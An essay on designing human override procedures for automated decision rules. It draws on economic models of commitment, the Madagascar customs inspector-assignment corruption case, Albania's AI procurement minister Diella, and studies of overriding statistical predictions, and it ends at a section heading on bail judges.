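# Designing override procedures that preserve the commitment value of automated decisions

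## What a committed rule buys and what an override gives back

A committed rule is a decision rule that an institution fixes in advance and binds itself to follow in each case. Customs services use such rules to choose which shipments to inspect, organ-allocation systems use them to rank patients, and blockchain networks use them to carry out transactions. Software now applies many of these rules. An override is a human decision that replaces or sets aside the rule's result in a particular case. Institutions keep overrides because every rule produces some errors, but they also have a reason to limit them. When people expect officials to follow the rule, they have little to gain from bribing or lobbying an official or exaggerating their own case. The rule's commitment value is the bribery, bias and gaming that this expectation prevents. Any override procedure gives up some of that value in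 exchange for corrected errors, and the designer's problem is to correct errors while giving up as little of it as possible.

A bribery case at the New York City Housing Authority (NYCHA), the largest public housing authority in the United States, illustrates most of the problem. NYCHA required competitive bidding for repair work, but below a threshold of up to $10,000, designated staff at a housing development could hire any contractor without collecting several bids or getting approval from anyone outside the development. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2025) reported in *All 70 NYCHA Employees Charged in February 2024 Sweep Convicted of Bribery* that staff typically demanded 10% to 20% of the contract's value, or $500 to $2,000 in cash. The 70 employees took more than $2.1 million, about $30,000 each, for contracts worth more than $15 million.

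The exception was meant to be faster than bidding, but it also gave one person on site something to sell. Under bidding, the lowest qualified offer wins, so a contractor who gives a superintendent $1,000 must still make the lowest offer, and one who can do that has no need to pay. The superintendent can still sell other things, such as a rival's figures or a signature on finished work, and some of the NYCHA defendants did take payment when they signed off. A rule removes only the discretion it covers, and people look for what remains. In Madagascar's customs service, for example, staff found a way round the computerised assignment of inspectors.

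### Bribery, bias and gaming

An exception can go wrong through three channels. In bribery, someone buys a favour from the person who can grant it.

Exceptions can fall into a biased pattern that nobody intended, even when the officials who grant them are honest and careful. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies caseworkers in the St. Louis homelessness system who can depart from a baseline assignment, for example by moving a household from an emergency shelter to scarcer transitional housing. Override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the peaks, and the researchers treat them as descriptive only. But their model shows that timing can matter even when the caseworker follows the best policy. A caseworker with one override and two periods in which to use it should use it in the first period only if the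 gain exceeds the average gain from waiting. In the last period, any gain is enough. A household that would benefit only a little could therefore be refused in the first period but get a place in the last, with no difference in its need.

Applicants game a rule by changing its inputs, or their case for an exception, to look more deserving than they are. A contractor might split a $30,000 job into pieces small enough to escape bidding. Pleading is also a form of gaming. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argued that when managers have discretion over decisions, the employees affected will waste time trying to influence those decisions. His remedy is to limit discretion most where a decision matters a great deal to the people competing for it and little to the organisation. An example is choosing which of two equally good contractors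 gets a small repair job.

Of the three channels, a committed rule reduces bribery the most. It reduces bias less completely. A formula can carry a bias of its own, but it applies that bias to everyone alike, and a reviewer can look for it. Gaming of the inputs may even increase, because applicants can learn from a published rule exactly which facts count. The clarity of the rule seems to matter here. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a study of dishonest reporting to human and algorithmic verifiers, supports algorithmic checking where the processing rules are transparent. Where they are complex or ambiguous, it recommends returning the checking to people, provided that the dishonesty this prevents is worth more than their wages.

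### When a bribe pays

From the payer's side, a bribe is worth offering when

*qV > b + dF*

Here *q* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *V* the value of the favour, *b* the bribe, *d* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that a $10,000 repair contract would bring the contractor a profit of $3,000, the bribe is $1,500 and the penalty is equivalent to $50,000. If one signature is enough, *q* is close to 1, and the bribe pays as long as the chance of detection is below 3%. If *q* falls to 0.6, the bribe pays only when the chance of detection is below 0.6%, and if *q* falls to 0.5, it never pays.

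For years the chance of detection at NYCHA must have looked small. THE CITY (2024), a local news outlet, reported that prosecutors dated the scheme back to 2013. Its own 2019 investigation had found about $250 million in small contracts going to a few vendors, and the city's Department of Investigation had repeatedly warned about the pattern, but the mass arrests didn't come until 2024. A visible suspicious pattern adds nothing to *dF* until someone acts on it. After the arrests, NYCHA adopted 14 new controls, three of them similar to ones it had rejected in 2021.

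The condition applies when the contractor pays first and loses the money if the attempt fails. If payment is due only on success, the condition becomes *q*(*V* − *b*) > *dF*, and a low *q* deters much less. In the example, with *q* at 0.5, the bribe is then profitable whenever the chance of detection is below 1.5%. The NYCHA defendants used both arrangements. Officials will refuse any bribe smaller than the punishment they expect for taking it, so harsher or more likely punishment of officials raises *b*.

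Four designs recur among institutions that want to allow overrides without selling them, and each acts on different terms.

| Design | What it is | Terms it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal-only review | No one may override on their own initiative. A party must file a challenge, and a reviewer judges it by a stated standard. | Lowers *q*, because a weak case should fail the standard. Raises *d*, because the challenge leaves a file. |
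| Supermajority panel | A group that can override only if more than a simple majority agrees, for example five of seven. | Raises *b*, because the payer needs several votes. Lowers *q*. Raises *d*, because any member approached may report it. |
| Mandatory delay | A fixed wait between the decision to override and the moment it takes effect. | Lowers *V* for favours that lose value with time. Raises *d*, and lowers *q* if someone can cancel the override during the wait. |
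| Public log | A published record of each override, with its author, grounds and beneficiary category. | Raises *d*. Raises *F* where exposure costs a career or future contracts. |

None of these effects is automatic. Capture, in which someone with a stake in the outcome controls a reviewer or panel, raises *q* again. If a panel's members all follow the chairman, bribing the panel costs no more than bribing him alone. A one-month delay barely reduces the value of a permanent tax exemption, and a log that nobody reads does not change *d*.

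The same inequality describes gaming if *b* stands for the effort or expense of preparing the misleading input or plea. It does not apply to bias, because nobody is weighing a gain against a risk. To address bias, the designer can only reduce the occasions for discretion or look for patterns of bias in past decisions.

### Why honest discretion can leave everyone worse off

An institution may need a committed rule even if its officials are incorruptible. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that policymakers who share an agreed social goal, understand the effects of what they do and choose the best action at every moment can still produce a worse outcome than a fixed rule would.

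Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses stand on it, the best course is to pay for dams and levees. In an illustration with invented figures, a house on the plain is worth 10 to its owner, floods will cost the owner 30 without a levee, and a levee costs taxpayers 20.

1. Once the house exists, a levee costing 20 prevents a loss of 30, so a well-meaning government builds it.
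2. The owner foresees this, builds, and gains 10 at no risk.
3. Society has spent 20 to produce a benefit of 10.

If the government could bind itself never to build levees, the owner would compare a gain of 10 with a loss of 30 and build somewhere else, and nobody would lose anything. The government chose correctly in step 1 given the situation it faced, but that situation arose because it was willing to choose that way.

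The general argument has two periods. The government chooses a policy π₁ and then π₂, while the public makes decisions x₁ and then x₂. Social welfare S depends on all four. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on the policy they expect in the second period as well as on the present one. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, and a government with discretion takes it as given. It sets π₂ so that

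∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government choosing the whole plan at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

∂x₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁].

The policy people expect later affects how they behave earlier. The best policy to commit to in advance matches the one that looks best when the time comes only if people do not respond to what they expect, or if their response makes no difference to welfare. Economists call the gap between the two policies the time-consistency problem, and the committee for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics identified it as the key insight of "Rules Rather than Discretion".

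Kydland and Prescott's best-known application is to inflation. Suppose unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government with discretion is always tempted to raise inflation above what people expect. People learn to expect this and build it into wages and prices, so inflation is higher and unemployment stays where it was. This happens even if people can only partially predict policy.

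Kydland and Prescott's model contains no bribery, and they wrote that the case against discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil". *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) stresses that, surprisingly, the problem arises even in a society of identical households, with no greedy despot and no conflict of interest. The argument therefore applies most directly to gaming, where people arrange the facts so that an exception becomes the sensible response, and only indirectly to bribery. In the model, an exception does harm by changing expectations, so one that nobody hears about does no harm. A bribed exception is usually secret, but it harms the losing bidder and the taxpayer whether or not anyone else learns of it.

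Kydland and Prescott left room for change. They proposed simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and institutions that make the rules slow and difficult to alter except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years.

### A rule that gives way at a price

Partial commitment can still be worth having. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best possible plan and then abandons it with a fixed probability, which the public knows. In the model, most of the gains from commitment come at relatively low levels of credibility. But the breaches in the model are random, whereas real overrides happen when someone wants one, so it matters which cases are overridden.

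Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, argued for combining a simple, verifiable rule with discretion for shocks so rare that nobody can write a good rule for them in advance. Susanne Lohmann gave the idea its standard form in 1992. In Lohmann's model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. People then expect low inflation, which is the benefit of commitment, but the banker does too little to cushion the economy when a shock hits output. The government therefore keeps the power to override the banker at a fixed cost *c*, and uses it only when the banker's policy would do more than *c* of extra harm.

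The central banker knows that the government will override a policy only when the harm from it exceeds *c*, the cost of overriding. In normal times the harm is below *c*, and the banker follows the preferred policy without interference. When an extreme shock arrives, the banker changes the policy just enough to make an override not worth its cost, so the government never has to use the power. A cost of zero would bring back full discretion, and an unlimited cost would make the policy rigid in a disaster, so the best cost lies somewhere between. Some countries' central bank laws contain an override clause of this kind.

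The value of *c* determines how large an error must be before someone will override it. Procedures that demand effort, time or exposure leave small mistakes in place but still allow large ones to be corrected. This is often worthwhile because the small mistakes, even if numerous, may add up to little harm.

The filter works only if the person deciding compares *c* with the harm to society. A bribed official compares it with the bribe, so a fixed cost selects the cases in which someone will pay the most, and a large private stake is no evidence of a large error. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, examined governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but can devalue at a cost, and concluded that the policymaker must bear that cost personally. A salary cut that goes back into the public budget would meet this condition. A cost borne by society does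 not bring the policymaker's choices into line with the best rule.

Even the right personal cost can fail. In Obstfeld's model, the government devalues when

(α − γ)(φ + k + u)² > *c*.

Here *u* is the shock to employment, *k* is a standing distortion that keeps employment too low, and φ is the devaluation that workers expect and have built into their wages. The weight α − γ measures how much a devaluation would relieve the damage. Suppose α − γ and *k* are both 1 and the cost *c* is 9. If workers expect no devaluation, only a shock larger than 2 triggers one. If they expect a devaluation of 1, their higher wages have already hurt employment, so a shock larger than 1 triggers it. Expecting an exception therefore makes it more likely, which can justify the expectation. The same cost can lead to a good outcome or to one far worse than under a completely rigid rule.

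The flood plain case is similar. If enough people build there because they expect a levee, the pressure to build one can outweigh any deterrent the designer planned. An override procedure needs a deterrent, but applicants must also believe from the start that exceptions will be rare.

### Why full commitment can itself be exploited

Kydland and Prescott's argument supports the tightest commitment an institution can manage, but *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives a reason to stop short of it. In the model, an institution must rely on what an applicant reports, as an insurer does when it asks about risk. The applicant knows the truth, can send any message at no cost and wants the same thing whatever the truth is, such as a low premium or a high audit score. The institution publishes a plan that assigns an outcome to each message. The plan binds with probability χ. Otherwise, a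 human reads the message, works out what it reveals and chooses the best outcome for the institution.

Under full commitment (χ = 1), if one message led to a better outcome for applicants than the others, every applicant would send it. To get informative answers, the plan must therefore make applicants indifferent between messages. But indifferent applicants have no reason to tell the truth and could answer at random, and the institution would still have to act on their answers. The institution's best possible payoff is very good, but it can guarantee only the payoff it would have had without asking.

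Some human discretion changes this, because the applicant now has to consider how a thinking reader will take the message. Iakovlev's simplest example has low and high types, outcomes from 0 to 1 and applicants who all want a higher number. The plan gives 0 to the message "low" and 1 to the message "high", and binds half the time. For both messages to remain in use, they must be equally attractive:

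½ · 0 + ½ · (human's response to "low") = ½ · 1 + ½ · (human's response to "high").

The human's response to "low" must then exceed the response to "high" by exactly 1, so it must be 1 for "low" and 0 for "high". A human acting in the institution's interest will respond that way only if every high type says "low" and every low type says "high". These answers are reversed, but they still fully reveal each type.

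Half the time the plan binds and gives the wrong outcome to an applicant whose type the institution could have inferred. The loss from these errors shrinks as the rule takes over more cases, because the gap between the plan's two outcomes only has to offset the human's influence. In this example the gap equals (1 − χ)/χ, which is 1 when the rule decides half the cases and about 0.05 when it decides 95% of them. Iakovlev therefore concludes that the best commitment is "necessarily partial but extensive", meaning that the share of human decisions can be as small as one likes, so long as it is not zero.

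The gain from partial commitment can be modest. In an insurance example with three types of applicant, the company's payoff is about 0.21 with no communication. The best partial commitment guarantees about 0.23. Full commitment could reach 0.27 if applicants cooperated, but it guarantees only 0.21. With two types of applicant, partial commitment can guarantee the full payoff that full commitment could reach with cooperation. These guarantees exclude the case in which every applicant sends the same message. Iakovlev rules out that case by assumption, and no mechanism in the model can prevent it.

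Three further assumptions limit how far the result applies to overrides. First, applicants can send any message equally easily, so the model fits self-reported claims better than measured facts such as a blood test. Second, the human reviewer is uncorrupted. A bribed reviewer would give the same answer whatever the message reveals, so human review would no longer discipline what applicants say. Third, human decisions arrive at random, at a rate the institution sets in advance, and applicants cannot request a human or choose which one they get. Most real override procedures begin with such a request, so the result supports sending a random sample of cases to human decision-makers better than it supports granting exceptions on petition. The result also implies that if a sympathetic rule and a sympathetic human reward the same story, every applicant will tell it.

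### Commitment kept and corrections kept

Comparing override procedures takes two measures, because a procedure can do well on one and badly on the other.

- **Commitment kept** is the share of improper override attempts that still fail once an override procedure exists.
- **Corrections kept** is the share of the rule's real errors that the procedure puts right.

A rule with no override scores 100% on commitment, the share of improper requests refused, and zero on correction, the share of errors fixed. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, 40 of them wrong, and receives 60 improper requests for exceptions. Under open discretion, its staff correct 36 errors and grant 45 improper requests, scoring 90% on correction and 25% on commitment. Under a stricter procedure, they correct 28 errors and grant 6 improper requests, scoring 70% on correction and 90% on commitment. Whether the stricter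 procedure is better depends on how much harm an uncorrected error does compared with an improper exception, which differs between a repair contract and a liver transplant.

Commitment kept equals 100% minus the average *q*, the term in the bribery condition, across improper attempts. It does not count the attempts that people never make, although preventing those is the main purpose of commitment. If the stricter procedure became well known and improper attempts fell from 60, with 6 successes, to 10, with 2 successes, commitment kept would drop from 90% to 80% even though there were fewer improper favours. A reviewer should therefore read the percentage alongside the number of improper favours.

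Corrections kept also omits the harm done when an honest official replaces a correct decision with a wrong one. The official has made no improper attempt and corrected no error, so neither measure counts the mistake. Someone has to check separately whether overrides are more accurate than the rule.

Both denominators, the number of errors the rule makes and the number of improper attempts, are hard to observe. An institution can estimate the first by re-examining a random sample of its decisions. Improper attempts come to light mainly when they succeed and someone investigates. The NYCHA convictions give a count of employees who took money, but there is no matching count of contractors whose offers were refused.

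## Finding the ways round the rule that already exist

A panel, a delay or a public log makes one route to an exception harder to use, but someone who wants a favour will compare all the routes. Suppose a favour is worth $3,000, and the bribe and the expected penalty together come to $1,500 on any route. If a new panel cuts the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.5, an attempt through the panel no longer pays. But if a technician can change the result in the database with a 0.95 chance of success, bribing the technician instead has an expected net gain of $1,350. The designer's first task is therefore to list everyone who can change an outcome, with or without permission.

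Four groups belong on the list:

- **People with a formal override**, such as the staff in American organ allocation who may offer a kidney out of the ranked order.
- **People who run the software.** Technicians, administrators and contractors may be able to change settings or records without using the override procedure at all.
- **People who supply the data.** Applicants, their agents and other officials enter the facts to which the rule applies.
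- **People who decide which cases reach the rule.** At NYCHA, a repair job priced below the threshold never went to bidding, and American prosecutors affect sentences through their choice of charge.

One person can belong to several groups. Most institutions know the first group well because their own regulations name its members, but at Madagascar's main port that group accounted for very little of the problem.

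### How the port assigned its inspectors

*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) studies the port of Toamasina, Madagascar, from 2015 to 2018. Customs collected almost half of the country's tax revenue, most of it at this port, where about 16 inspectors worked at a time. Each oversaw about $17 million in taxes a year on a salary of about $11,000. In a national survey of inspectors, only 6% believed customs punished unethical conduct.

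A shipment went through five steps:

1. A customs broker, a licensed agent acting for the importer, registered a declaration of the goods in the customs software.
2. An outside firm called GasyNet and the customs service's own risk unit scored the risk of fraud, and recommended either a check of the documents or a physical inspection.
3. The software assigned the declaration to whichever inspector on duty had the fewest pending. The port manager could then reassign it to someone else.
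4. The inspector checked the declaration, corrected it if necessary and set the taxes and penalties. The inspector could also change the recommended type of inspection.
5. The importer or broker paid, and customs released the goods.

The committed rule is the assignment in step 3. Fast inspectors received more declarations because they finished their work sooner, but no broker should have been able to choose an inspector. A broker could still bribe whichever inspector the software picked, but had to open negotiations while the goods waited, perhaps with someone who would refuse or report the offer. A broker who could choose the inspector could agree on the bribe before the ship arrived.

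The formal override was the port manager's power to reassign declarations, mainly for days when an inspector was ill or failed to turn up. The manager used it for 6% of declarations. The other three groups were present too. The IT department ran the software. Brokers supplied the values and weights, and GasyNet supplied risk scores. A trusted-trader programme let members import goods with minimal checks, so whoever controlled admission also controlled which shipments faced a normal inspection.

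### A test for pairs that meet too often

The researchers looked for brokers and inspectors who were paired more often than chance would explain. The most direct check would have been to rerun the rule on every declaration and compare the results with the real assignments, but the software didn't record which inspectors were logged on at a given time or exactly when it made each assignment.

If the software follows the rule, an inspector who handles 10% of all the port's declarations should handle about 10% of each broker's. The number will vary by luck, and the binomial distribution gives the size of that variation. If a broker files *n* declarations and the inspector's overall share is *p*, the probability that the inspector receives exactly *x* of them is

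*P*(*x*) = [*n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!)] · *p*ˣ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Suppose a broker files 50 declarations in half a year and the inspector's overall share is 10%. The expected number is 5.

| Declarations that reach this inspector | Chance of at least that many under the rule |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 12% |
| 11 | about 0.9% |
| 15 | about 1 in 13,500 |

Eight declarations could easily be chance. Eleven would be statistically significant at the 1% level, and fifteen would be very hard to explain by chance. With fifteen, the inspector would have 30% of the broker's declarations, compared with the 10% the rule predicts.

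A reviewer who tests many pairs will flag some innocent ones. Toamasina had about 690 pairs in a typical half-year, so a 1% threshold could flag as many as seven by luck. Chalendard and colleagues flagged 23 on average, involving 10 of the 16 inspectors and 14 of the 45 brokers. Their test was also stricter than the example. Because inspectors' true shares had to be estimated, they simulated 1,000 plausible sets of shares and flagged a pair only if it crossed the 1% threshold in at least 99% of them. A second method, which allowed for inspectors' working days and the type of goods, gave almost the same answer.

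They then ran the test on shipments for which nobody had much reason to choose an inspector. The share of declarations handled by a flagged pair was zero for goods that owed no tax and 1% for trusted traders' goods, compared with about 10% for ordinary taxable shipments.

The test has two weaknesses. It flags pairs rather than individual declarations, so some declarations that a flagged pair handled will have reached the inspector properly. It also works only if some inspectors are more willing to take bribes than others. If every inspector at the port had charged the same bribe, brokers would have had no reason to choose among them, and the test would have found nothing. A clean result therefore rules out the steering of cases but not other forms of bribery.

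### What the flagged pairs had in common

An unusual pairing could have an innocent cause, so the researchers compared the shipments. Half of the flagged pairs' declarations carried a potential tax bill above $20,000, compared with a quarter of the rest. The flagged pairs' goods also had higher risk scores and tax rates, and brokers had declared lower prices for them relative to similar imports.

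Inspectors should have examined such shipments more closely. Instead, for every 10 percentage points of excess dealings between an inspector and a broker, the inspector cleared declarations about 20% faster, saving roughly four hours, and was 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average rate of only 8%. These estimates control for differences between individual inspectors, brokers and types of goods. Also controlling for how often the two had dealt with each other before, or how busy the inspector was, changed the results little.

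To estimate the cost, the researchers calculated the tax due on each shipment from prices recorded by the exporting countries and container weights measured at the port. By this estimate, the flagged declarations would have brought in 26% more tax, or about $2,960 each, without the excess dealings. The port's total revenue would have been about 3% higher. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it covers only this scheme.

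In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss. The port would not have found them from its performance figures. The inspector with the largest losses still collected about $6.5 million per half-year, against an average of $4.8 million, because the steered shipments were so valuable. An institution that judges its officials by total output could therefore promote people it should investigate. The shortfall showed up only in a comparison of high-value shipments, where inspectors with more suspicious pairings collected less on each shipment.

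### How much came from the manager and how much from IT staff

The customs records held both the software's first assignment and the final one, so Chalendard and colleagues could run the test before and after the manager's changes. The sample had 45,058 declarations.

| Method | Flagged after the software's assignment | Flagged after the manager's reassignments |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with each inspector's overall share | 4,459 (9.9%) | 4,661 (10.3%) |
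| Method allowing for working days and type of goods | 4,800 (10.7%) | 4,545 (10.1%) |

By either method, nearly all of the problem existed before the manager intervened. The manager's net contribution was 0.4 percentage points by the first method and slightly negative by the second, though reassignments in opposite directions could have offset each other. The paper does not break down the lost revenue by route.

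The manager probably took part in the manipulation. Reassignments were meant to cover absences, so they should have been random with respect to the broker. But the manager was much more likely to move a declaration if the software had first sent it to an inspector outside the broker's usual circle. Declarations that the manager moved to a favoured inspector produced no increase in fraud findings, although reassigned declarations in general did. The manager might also have told IT staff what to do before the first assignment, which would not be visible in the data. When the researchers presented their early results, the manager acknowledged that manipulation was common.

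The evidence against the IT department is partly circumstantial, because no one observed a bribe. But an outside auditor found that staff were using the administrator account, which can override the system's basic settings, several times a day, when normal use would be a few times a year. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the IT head's office, although the department doesn't ordinarily receive clients. Inspectors had noticed irregularities too, and one had worked at the port for seven months without ever handling a declaration from certain brokers.

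If the customs service had responded by requiring five of seven senior officials to approve every reassignment, the panel would have reviewed 6% of declarations, and the IT department could have kept steering the rest.

### What happened when an outside firm took over

After seeing the early results, the head of customs suspended the head of the IT department and punished several inspectors or pressed them to retire. On 18 November 2017, customs also put GasyNet in charge of assigning inspectors, which it did at random using its own software. The suspicious pairings fell almost to zero, and tax revenue per declaration rose.

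About four months later, the pairings reappeared. GasyNet's software could assign a declaration only after receiving an automatic notification of it from the customs system, and IT staff had found that they could temporarily switch these notifications off. A broker could keep a shipment out of the random draw by registering it during that interval, though this also excluded shipments from innocent brokers who happened to register then. Over the year, staff withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%.

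The withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors who had dealt with the same brokers suspiciously often before the reform. Over a third involved one of these flagged pairs. Among the declarations GasyNet assigned, there were hardly any suspicious pairings except during a period of strikes, when fewer inspectors were at work. Those accidental pairings brought no faster clearance and no leniency over fraud. This is the best evidence that the earlier pattern was corruption, because if familiarity between broker and inspector had explained it, the accidental pairings should have had the same effect.

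The second scheme was smaller than the first but, by Chalendard and colleagues' estimates, cost almost as much in lost revenue. Withheld declarations handled by a flagged pair made up only about 2.6% of the total, a quarter of the earlier share. But each would have brought in about $11,200 more without the manipulation, nearly four times the earlier figure, and the port's revenue would again have been 2.6% higher. The estimates are crude, but they fit the idea that people save the manipulation for the shipments on which they stand to gain the most, because switching off a notification takes coordination and leaves traces whatever the shipment is worth.

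The IT department no longer controlled the assignment of declarations, but it still controlled which ones reached the rule. Suspending the head of the department had not changed that. GasyNet exposed the scheme with a simple daily comparison of its own list of assigned declarations and the customs list of cleared ones. The cleared declarations missing from GasyNet's list were the ones that had been withheld. The scheme came to light only in November 2018, roughly eight months after the pairings returned. A daily comparison from the first day of the reform would have caught it within a week.

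Customs eventually stopped the withholding with better IT infrastructure, and random assignment by an outside party became standard practice. In the World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, three of the researchers describe how the reform met with strikes, personal threats and intimidation by politically connected firms that had lost their privileges, and argue that technical staff need political backing from the top if such changes are to last. An outside operator also adds its own staff to the people who can change outcomes. GasyNet already supplied the risk scores, and after the reform it chose the inspectors as well.

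### Albania's AI minister

Albania has promised much more from software than Madagascar did. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister overseeing all public procurement. According to the Tirana Times (2025), Rama said it would be immune to bribes and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella had started earlier that year as a chatbot that helped citizens use e-Albania, the government's online portal.

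No public evidence shows that Diella has ever decided a tender. Five months after the announcement, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reported in August that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. However, according to Alfapress, an Albanian outlet relaying a New York Times report, outside analysts credited the AI ministry with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions. But none of these reports identifies a contract that Diella awarded, and the government had publicized the idea so heavily that it would have had good reason to announce one.

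The latest plans give Diella a smaller role than promised. In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), on the news site Albeu, reported that businesses will no longer have to collect paperwork for each bid because Diella will manage a virtual file for every firm. The headline of 24 ore's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara, Rama* (2026), published the same day, described Diella as overseeing the process, which is still less than choosing winners.

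Software can affect who wins a contract even if a human committee signs every award. An official may have to reject the lowest bid because the bidder's file lacks a tax certificate, and a high risk score may bring one bidder more scrutiny than its rivals. In such cases, the inventory would include anyone who can edit the files or adjust the scores.

The National Agency for the Information Society, known as AKSHI, built Diella and runs the portal and the state's databases. It is also under criminal investigation. The reports mix several kinds of claim, which a reviewer should keep apart:

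- **Official steps.** In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption court ordered measures, including house arrest, against senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors have since charged the agency's director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.
- **Allegations.** Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.
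- **Findings of guilt.** There were none in any of these reports. As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, according to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, an investigative journalism network whose work IntelliNews summarised. Anliker, writing for a Swiss newspaper, does refer to an indictment. In September the investigation was still open, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported.

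Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and none of the reports accuses anyone of tampering with it. Alfapress raised the possibility of someone programming such a system to ignore evidence of corruption or feeding it inaccurate data. An inventory has to include what the operators could do, even without proof that anyone has done it.

On that basis, Diella's arrangements already look weak. AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, as Anliker notes, and the presidential decree that appointed the government also made the prime minister directly responsible for Diella. The same office therefore oversees both the system and the agency that maintains it. According to the Anti-Corruption Portal's *AI to Combat Corruption in Procurement in Albania* (2025), AKSHI built Diella on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI technology, so an outside supplier could also affect the results by changing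 the underlying model. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but if AKSHI did the auditing, it would be checking a system it operates.

The alleged kidnapping also matters because people who can stop a complaint from arriving can change an outcome as surely as those who can grant an exception. If the prosecutors are right, someone attacked the procedure for correcting bad decisions by frightening the person who was using it.

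### A checklist for the inventory

1. Follow a few real cases from registration to final outcome. Write down every person, user account and outside firm that touched each one, including the suppliers of the software.
2. For each formal override, record who holds it, how often they use it and on what grounds. Check the grounds against an independent record. If the manager reassigned a file because an inspector was ill, the attendance sheet should agree.
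3. List every account that can change settings, records or results without going through the override procedure. Compare its actual use with the use that maintenance would require, and send the activity log to someone outside the department that runs the system.
4. For each fact the rule relies on, name the person who supplies it and anyone who would gain from an error. Look for a second measurement, as the port's container scales provided for declared weights.
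5. List the exemptions, thresholds and special programmes that keep cases away from the rule. Every day, compare the cases that entered the institution with the cases the rule decided, and explain each difference.
6. Save what it takes to rerun the rule: the version in force, the inputs, the time and the staff on duty. Rerun a random sample. Where the records are missing, test for officials and applicants who meet too often.
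7. Compare officials on similar cases. Total output can make the worst offender look like the best performer.
8. Rank the routes by the money or harm that could pass through them. A route that carries 3% of cases may carry most of the valuable ones.
9. Find out who could discourage, delay or lose a complaint, and give complainants a way to file that avoids those people.
10. Ask junior staff which cases they never see.
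11. Repeat the exercise after every reform, starting in the first week. Begin with the people who lost a power in the reform and list the powers they still have.

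## Testing whether human overrides correct errors, and setting what may be overridden

An inventory shows who can override the rule, but not whether their overrides improve decisions. Before choosing a procedure, the designer should therefore ask how often the rule errs and whether people can tell when it does.

Suppose a rule gets 40 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and staff put 28 of the 40 right. If they also overturn 28 of the 960 correct decisions, which is only 2.9% of them, the agency ends up with as many errors as it started with. In general, overrides reduce the number of errors only when

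*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*

*e* is the share of the rule's decisions that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong decisions that staff override, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that they override. The condition assumes that each case has only two possible results and that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. It gets harder to meet as the rule improves. If the rule erred in 1% of cases instead of 4%, and staff still caught 70% of the errors, the condition would hold only if they overturned no more than 0.7% of the correct decisions.

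### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula uses a professor's age, academic field and personality score to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Any sensible person would override that prediction after hearing from the professor's doctor that he has just broken his leg.

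This override works because anyone can verify a broken leg, its effect on the outcome is close to certain, and it is too rare for a formula to include. Most reasons for departing from a formula are weaker. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because the pattern of his own life determines whether he will. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But an official who doesn't know all the causes in a case still has to make a prediction, and the frequency in similar cases may be the best guide available.

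By 1954 researchers had published about 20 comparisons of formulas with expert judgement, and the formula did at least as well in every one. In 2021 Hemmer and colleagues reviewed 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and people advised by the algorithm. The advised people did best in only 16 of them.

Some risk tools for offenders have a built-in override. Parent et al. (2022), in *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI*, examine a tool for young people that lets clinicians move a case to a higher or lower risk category in exceptional circumstances, and they cite earlier studies in which such changes made the tool's predictions less accurate. Cohen et al. point out in *Risk Assessment Overrides* that an override differs somewhat from unaided judgement, because the official has presumably taken the score into account. The long record of formulas outperforming unaided experts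 therefore can't settle whether overrides correct errors, and the most useful evidence comes from officials who saw a recommendation and were free to reject it.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

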